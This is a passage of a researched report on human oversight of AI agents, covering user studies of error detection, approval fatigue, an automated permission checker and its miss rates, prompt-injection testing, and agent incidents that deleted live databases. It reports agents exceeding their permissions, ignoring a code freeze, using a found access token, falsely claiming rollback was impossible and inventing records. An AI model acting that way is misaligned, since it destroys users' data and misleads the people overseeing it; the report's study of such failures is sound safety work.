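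Designers can also give people more time by limiting what the automation can do. Boeing had already built a more forgiving version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the column, as pilots naturally do when the nose drops.

The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX works in a similar way. Boeing said in 2019 that the system would act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to overcome its total effect with the column. Boeing also updated its manuals and training, and the aircraft returned to service after being grounded for about 20 months.

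Comparing two sensors makes a false activation much less likely, but it cannot show which sensor is wrong. MCAS can stay off when they disagree, but a system that an aircraft needed constantly would require another source of information. Two sensors could also fail in the same way and agree on a false reading. The limit on MCAS's power protects against that too, because pilots can hold the nose up while they work out what has happened.

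## AI agents on the computer: can users find the errors?

Users of an AI agent may get no sign of an error, whereas a pilot can feel the nose of an aircraft dropping. For example, someone who asks an agent to compare ticket prices may get a wrong total and buy the wrong tickets without noticing.

A *computer-use agent* operates a browser, files and programs much as a person would. The user types a task, and a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a button. The software carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the model chooses the next action. A mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones. Most agents display a *trace* so that users can check the work. The trace records the agent's steps and reasons, and may include its plan, descriptions of its actions, and screenshots.

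### Where the user can step in

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Microsoft Research built to study how people and agents work together. One language model, the orchestrator, writes a plan and assigns each step to a specialised agent. One agent operates the browser, another writes and runs code, and a third handles files. The orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, whom the software treats as another member of the team.

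Suppose an employee asks Magentic-UI to book a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. The agent first shows its plan as a list of steps in plain language. The employee can correct the booking link or the pick-up point, and the agent starts only after the employee accepts the plan. While it works, the employee can pause it and take over the browser, perhaps to choose a different seat. The agent asks for approval before it confirms the booking. At the end, the employee can check the answer by reviewing the steps or asking questions.

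The developers sorted the agent's possible actions into three classes to determine when it should ask for approval. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might open a menu or pay for a flight, so a separate language model is used to check whether each click needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues wanted the agent to interrupt its user as little as possible, so they instructed the orchestrator to try the other agents before asking the user for help. They chose this instruction after using the system informally, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. An agent that rarely asks for help is pleasant to use, but the user then has to notice when something needs correcting.

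### Wrong prices and missing recipes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well users of Magentic-UI notice errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Many of them said that they would want to leave an agent working and come back later. The researchers left out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults:

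| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these are not typical failure rates. The rates also combine the agent's mistakes with the users' failure to correct them, like the harm rate in the earlier formula. The aquarium task roughly separates the two. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Detection was therefore one half and recovery was zero, though six attempts are far too few to give reliable rates.

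In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A trace is the agent's own account of its work, so it can contain the same mistake as the result.

A trace also makes it hard to see which steps the agent skipped. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the website's examples of appetisers. A user reading the list of completed steps would have had to realise on their own that this step was missing.

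Some results were wrong only for certain users. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for instance by using the average or the highest price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. The researchers accepted such default choices unless the participant had specified something else, so a stricter count would have found more failures.

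Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

The second study tested shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand. Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants could always see the full trace.

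| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but the gap between 39% and 65% is only six verdicts out of 23. Each summary was also tested on a different set of three tasks, so the specification may look best only because its tasks were easier.

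Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a plan for the aquarium task can look sensible whether the agent reads the price of a child's ticket or guesses it.

Some invented numbers show how little a reasonable process proves. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 90% of those that end in a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is:

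(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 71%

The user has learned almost nothing from reading the process but may feel they have checked the answer. An odd-looking process would be more useful, because it would lower the chance to 54%. Some participants found errors by noticing a step they would not have taken.

Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The physicians in the dermatology study also tended to accept wrong advice when its sources seemed to support it.

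### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers again prepared the summaries by hand, and they gave a requirement a green tick if the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met it.

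They reported the results as *effect sizes*, which express a difference in relation to how much individual results vary:

effect size = (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / standard deviation

Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, a difference of −41 seconds. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about −0.66, or −0.65 after a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever the sign.

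| | Old interface | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the user caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the user missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

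Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, up from 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one. So the new interface did not help them catch more errors, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to this.

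Twelve people have a 97% chance of revealing a problem that affects a quarter of users, by the formula used earlier for medical devices, but they are too few to measure a modest improvement. With 48 verdicts for each interface, the study would probably have missed any rise in accuracy smaller than about 20 percentage points, so a better version of the interface might still help. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, so that gain could be due to chance. The interval for false confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 22 missed errors, several of which may have come from the same people.

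The participants probably checked more carefully than they would at home, because they knew their job was to judge the answers. Many used the browser to redo the task themselves, and an agent saves little work if its user has to do that every time.

### How developers check coding agents

Software developers can read what a coding agent writes and often know its weaknesses. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of such agents in July and August 2025. These developers set limits before the agent started, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the results.

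Most of the developers did not plan to read an agent's reasoning while it worked. They had usually divided the job into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review afterwards. When they spotted a mistake midway, correcting the agent did not always work, and one developer preferred to stop it and start again.

The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One compared reviewing it to reading someone else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, it could also change other parts of the program, so they had to review everything again.

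The developers used four shortcuts. Some read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some relied on the code passing its tests, although tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. They also skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd, and they trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One said of an unfamiliar code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" This last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake by chance.

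Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than people can read. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews cannot show how many errors either of them missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks.

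### Why people stop reading approval requests

Asking for permission before each risky action is meant to keep users in control, but they can stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which originally asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files.

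Approving requests without reading them is an understandable habit. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, finding each dangerous one would take a developer nearly three hours of reading. A developer who approved them all unread would be right 999 times out of 1,000 and get back to work sooner. The dangerous request also looks much like the others, and its damage may not appear until later.

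According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they seem to consider some questions. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and a plan is easier to understand than a computer command.

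Measuring users' attention requires planting errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the wording of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests.

The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring, and none of their own work was at risk. People may be more careful with their own files, so the 13.6% detection rate could underestimate how often they catch dangerous requests in ordinary use. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomly chose when the dangerous request appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. The company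 also had a commercial reason to replace approval requests, since an agent that does not stop to ask can work alone for longer. Even so, the detection rate is so low that these objections would have to be very strong to justify relying on routine approval as a safeguard.

### What usage records show

Companies that run agents can also see what millions of users do in their own work over many months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

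Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption does not show that the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

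The agent's questions are another form of control. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The records do not show whether it asked at the right moments.

Usage records are good for detecting changes in people's habits, but they give little evidence of whether those habits are safe. They don't show whether a user studied a command before approving it, or which errors everyone missed. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the interactions, and its privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

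The records do show when people find a control so tiresome that they remove it. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, and about half of active users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. For these users, poor usability had become a safety problem, because they were no longer asked before some actions they might have wanted to stop.

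Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, took a similar view in June 2026, when he argued that human review fails quickly because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), however, reports that three months earlier the company had increased human involvement after outages on its shopping website, one of which involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. The two positions can be reconciled, since carefully reviewing one important change is a different job from approving hundreds of small ones.

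### Do agents make their overseers worse?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes weak oversight to the design of current agents. Users must do their own work while supervising the agent. To approve a step properly, they must understand it as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences. Agents mostly display their own processing, which is not necessarily what a person needs to make that decision. Laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight of certain systems, but the paper argues that such rules rarely address whether people can provide it.

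The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals and ratings to evaluate or train their models. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and confident. If that approval counts as a success in training, the next model will produce more such summaries, which are even easier to approve unread, even if nobody intends this. The third Magentic-UI study supports one step of the loop, since a tidier presentation raised users' confidence without helping them find errors. Nobody appears to have shown that the whole loop occurs.

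The proposed remedies add effort at selected moments. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's, or review related changes together. Employers could rotate staff, schedule breaks and have people regularly work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output, and give a break or retraining to anyone who misses them. Airports use the same method when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

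The argument is strongest on approval fatigue, which the experiment with 1,053 testers measured directly. It is weaker on lasting loss of ability, where the evidence includes self-reports and the Polish colonoscopy study, in which detection may have fallen for other reasons. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that users can judge a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. That difference is real, but some adaptation is still possible.

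The paper acknowledges that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. If users respond to the extra effort as many did to permission requests, they will switch off these safeguards, so employers may need to enforce them.

### Fewer questions and automated checks

The alternative is to let software check routine actions and save the user's attention for a few decisions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. A second language model examines potentially risky actions before they happen. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

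The checking model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the checker toward a bad decision. Including the agent's messages and command results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. People reviewing a trace, by contrast, usually see the explanations first.

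Anthropic gave the checker the same dangerous commands that its testers had seen:

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The checker caught 89%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised this only to 89.6%, because testers refused six of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. However, the testers were answering a stream of requests. Someone who saw only the few most doubtful ones might do much better, but Anthropic did not test this.

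Clearly dangerous commands are also the easy cases. In an earlier test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

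*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Anthropic's permission checker with deliberately ambiguous requests and found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. This was partly because the checker does not examine some file edits, which Anthropic lets through because developers can normally review and undo them.

Some evidence comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a language model graded the harm.

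In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The attacks covered 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, so up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This protects users even when they and the checker both miss an attack, but it limits what the agent can do.

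Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Its experiment suggests that these reviews should look very different from a routine request that someone can dismiss with a click.

A well-timed question could have caught the aquarium error, but a check for dangerous commands would not have, because estimating a ticket price damages nothing on the computer. An agent that cannot find a price could stop and ask whether to estimate it, look elsewhere or leave the total incomplete. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted more clarifying questions, preferably grouped into one interruption, and wanted to suggest alternatives instead of only accepting or rejecting an action. Developers could test such questions by giving agents tasks with a missing fact, then counting how many users get the right answer and how many turn the questions off.

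## Coding agents that delete data: undoing an error

A coding agent can delete a company's records with a single command. If approval fatigue leads the user to approve it, the harm depends on r, the chance of recovery in the earlier formula.

### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

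Lemkin's app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no setting to enforce it.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, a day after he announced the deletion, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks that included database changes. A good backup does not help a user who believes it is gone, so the agent's false answer could have reduced r to zero. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge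 such an answer.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The shared database is a better explanation, because the agent could not have deleted live data without access to it.

Within days, Replit announced separate test and live databases, easier rollback, a planning mode that changes nothing, and agent access to its documentation. Replit says the agent can no longer modify the live database directly. But when a user publishes an app, Replit copies structural changes from the test database to the live one. If the agent has deleted a column in testing and the user does not notice, publishing the app deletes that column from the live database too.

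### PocketOS: the backups seemed to go too

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was working in PocketOS's test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database.

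Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they seemed to be gone as well. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

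Railway could recover the data because it also kept copies elsewhere in case of disasters such as hardware failure. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

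Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee replied that such deletions were permanent. Railway did not extend the 48-hour delay to requests from programs until after the PocketOS deletion.

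In both incidents, an agent doing development work could reach live data, and only written instructions protected that data. Lemkin's app did not separate test data from live data. PocketOS had separate environments but left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Replit's remedy would therefore not have been enough for PocketOS, which also needed a key with narrower powers. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer one. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the process made the broadest key the easiest to create.

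### A deletion that the user let happen

Nobody asked Lemkin or Crane before the deletion, but a case from February 2026 suggests that asking might not have saved the data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code wiped the website of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' coursework.

Claude had advised Grigorev to keep a new project separate from the live site's infrastructure, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He caught the first error himself, when the agent's plan listed as new many components that already existed. The agent then began removing the duplicates and said it would be "cleaner and simpler" to delete everything listed in the project's inventory. Grigorev found this logical and did not stop it. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the inventory with an older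 one that included the live site.

The deletion also removed every backup he could see. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. In the other two cases, too, data that had seemed lost had survived.

### Designing for recovery

Some safeguards, such as previews, work before the agent acts. A preview shows the user what would change, often as a list of additions and deletions. One helped Grigorev notice the first error, but a preview is useful only if it includes every effect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a case from a developer's Reddit post in which the agent ran a command for comparing database structures. The command needed a disposable database, which it would erase first, but the agent gave it the live one, and all 22 tables were affected. A user asked to approve this command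 might well have agreed if it was described only as a "diff".

Separating test systems from live ones limits what a mistake can affect. The agent works on a copy, and its changes reach customers only when someone publishes them. The two systems need separate access keys as well as separate databases.

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a project that the user can return to. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, explains that it should include both the code and the database. If a user restores only last week's code, that code may query a column that the agent has since renamed. Yet a Replit rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and the live database needs a separate procedure. One reason for the separation is that rolling back live data would also discard customers' recent orders, but someone in a hurry could restore the code and assume that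 the data had come back too.

Undo should be easy to find and should not depend on the agent's advice. Cohoon (2026) traces this principle to a 1990 paper by Molich and Nielsen, who asked designers to provide "clearly marked exits". Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a set time, so an action that would otherwise be final can be undone. This protects only what the provider controls. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted the contents of a database but not the volume that held it, and was told that this was a very different scenario from PocketOS's.

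Actions that cannot be undone still need confirmation. The prompt should show the consequence, such as "erase 14,000 live bookings", and the agent should not be able to answer it. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message.

### Why a file is easier to restore than an email

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, the user must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A private file with a saved copy meets all three. A sent email fails the last two, because the user cannot delete it from the recipient's inbox or make the recipient forget it. A payment also fails the second, because somebody else controls the account that received the money.

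When exact restoration is impossible, a *compensating action* may reduce or cancel the effect through a new action, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to 1987 database research by Garcia-Molina and Salem, and describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies it to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel, but cannot get a hire car, would cancel the hotel first and then the flight, though the traveller might still have to pay a cancellation fee.

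Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes (the examples here are illustrative):

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| Restorable | Editing a private file with a saved copy | Go ahead, then notify the user |
| Compensable | Booking a room with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
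| Irreversible | Emailing a customer list to an outsider | Never act alone |

Designers can also delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task has passed its checks. An email can easily be deleted while it is in the outbox.

### Four measures of recovery

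*Time to detect* is the time from the error until someone notices it, and *time to restore* is the time from then until the system works again. The *share of state restored* is the proportion of lost data that is recovered correctly. *Recent work lost* is the work done between the last usable copy and the error. With one backup a day and errors at random times, this loss averages 12 hours of work and is 24 hours at worst.

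| | SaaStr | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Not reported | Under 10 minutes | About an hour or less |
| Time to restore | About a day after the first post | About three days | About 24 hours |
| Share restored | Apparently all | Apparently all | Apparently all |
| Recent work lost | Not reported | Three months at first, then apparently none | None reported |

The last two rows rely mostly on the owners' own accounts. Grigorev counted 1,943,200 rows in one restored table, but without a count from just before the deletion, we can't tell whether any were missing. The three cases are not typical, because errors that nobody notices never make the news. Recovery can also fail. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire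 edit weeks before release*. The backup system failed, and the makers had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

### A confirmation prompt compared with an undo

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 risky actions, 100 of which are mistakes, and rebuilding the work lost to each mistake takes 40 hours. These numbers are all invented. With a confirmation prompt, the user spends ten seconds on each request and stops 15 mistakes. With an undo, the user sees no prompts but notices 80 mistakes in time. The undo works for 95% of those and takes an hour each time.

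| | Prompt | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes stopped beforehand | 15 | 0 |
| Mistakes undone afterwards | 0 | 76 |
| Mistakes that cause a lasting loss | 85 | 24 |
| Hours reading prompts | 28 | 0 |
| Hours restoring data | 0 | 76 |
| Hours rebuilding lost work | 3,400 | 960 |
| Total hours | 3,428 | 1,036 |

The user would have to stop about 75 of the 100 mistakes for the prompts to do as well as the undo. Using both would bring the total down to about 908 hours, so the prompts would still be worth reading. But if only ten of the 10,000 actions were mistakes, prompts added to the undo would take 28 hours to read and save about 16.

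The result reverses for actions that cannot be undone. If all 100 mistakes were emails to the wrong people, the undo could not reverse any of them, and the total would be 4,000 hours, more than with the prompt.

### What happens when researchers test rollback

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. They used four small files and varied what happened between the edit and the undo. Each result was the same for all four files:

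| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

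Restoring the whole file recovered the original text perfectly every time, but it also destroyed a colleague's work in all eight cases that included any. A test that checked only for the original text would have missed this loss. PocketOS probably faced the same problem on a larger scale. Its customers were using the three-month-old copy while Railway recovered the full database, so the recovered database could not have contained the bookings they made in the meantime.

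The same study found that recovery can depend on details users are unlikely to consider. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The tests were small, used artificial data, and did not cover two people making changes at the same moment. They are good evidence that an undo can fail in these ways, but they did not measure how often it does.

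Waghmare and Sufi also checked whether sorting actions by reversibility would reduce approval requests. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the requests their system would have made. Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one of the system's requests. The system did better against attacks. It would have requested approval for the harmful action in all 29 runs that the researchers could analyse, compared with 18 for the simple rule. This advantage came entirely from treating web browsing as a possible way to leak data.

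Good recovery does not automatically mean that an agent can ask fewer questions. That depends largely on how many of its actions can be undone, and people may disagree about which ones can. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that have some effect, they labelled 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious.

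Other researchers let the agent undo its own work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and environment together, but keeps a record of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool for when it is repeating itself or has relied on a wrong assumption. These methods could repair many errors before a user sees them. But the agent has to recognise the error first, and Grigorev's agent deleted a live website while apparently tidying up.

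### Can good recovery replace prior approval?

Undo can largely replace approval for a private draft or a test database. The user loses a few minutes at most, and judging a finished result is often easier than judging a proposed command. Abdelwahab similarly argues: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all got their data back, while approval failed in the one case where the user had a chance to object.

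Restoring deleted data does not undo harm that occurred while it was missing. Railway's copy was apparently complete, but it came too late to help the people waiting at a rental desk on Saturday morning. A hospital that lost its drug charts for three days could not consider even a full restoration a success.

Undoing an error also fails when its effects spread to people or systems outside the user's control. After PocketOS restored the old backup, its newest customers had no account in the database, but the separate payment service was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Leaked personal data is worse, since no later action can make it private again.

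An undo, like the pilots' override on the 737 MAX, has a deadline, so it can't fix an error that nobody notices in time. Railway's deadline is 48 hours. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a live database. If an agent deletes a table that the accounts department opens once a month, the last good copy will probably have expired before anyone looks. Invented data can hide a loss for even longer. Lemkin found that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, and a user who checked only that the table contained data would have seen nothing wrong.

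Easy undo may also encourage people to take more risks. In the invented example, undo would lose its advantage over the prompt if users relaxed so much that the agent made about 3.3 times as many mistakes. Whether people react that strongly is unknown, and the evidence from these incidents is anecdotal. Grigorev admitted that he had relied too much on backups he had never fully tested. He now runs the agent's commands himself, and every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read one table. This check would detect a backup that does not open, but not one that is missing half of the coursework.

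## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: the duty of human oversight

Replit and Railway tightened their safeguards only after customers had lost data. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, will require the makers of some AI systems to provide for human control before they put a system on the market.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. A company cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve every decision. Draft guidelines from the European Commission, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), state that a system's category does not depend on whether a person takes part in its decisions.

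### Five things an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

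*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes an example of a hiring system that makes the requirements easier to picture. Applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and an AI scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the hiring manager who oversees such a system to:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong. Bad sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.
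- Stay aware of automation bias. A manager who has just seen a score of 38 may watch the recording looking for faults.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of doing the job well.
- Ignore, override or reverse the output, for example by inviting someone with a low score or withdrawing a rejection.
- Intervene in the system, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Stopping it halfway through a batch should not send rejections to everyone it has not yet scored.

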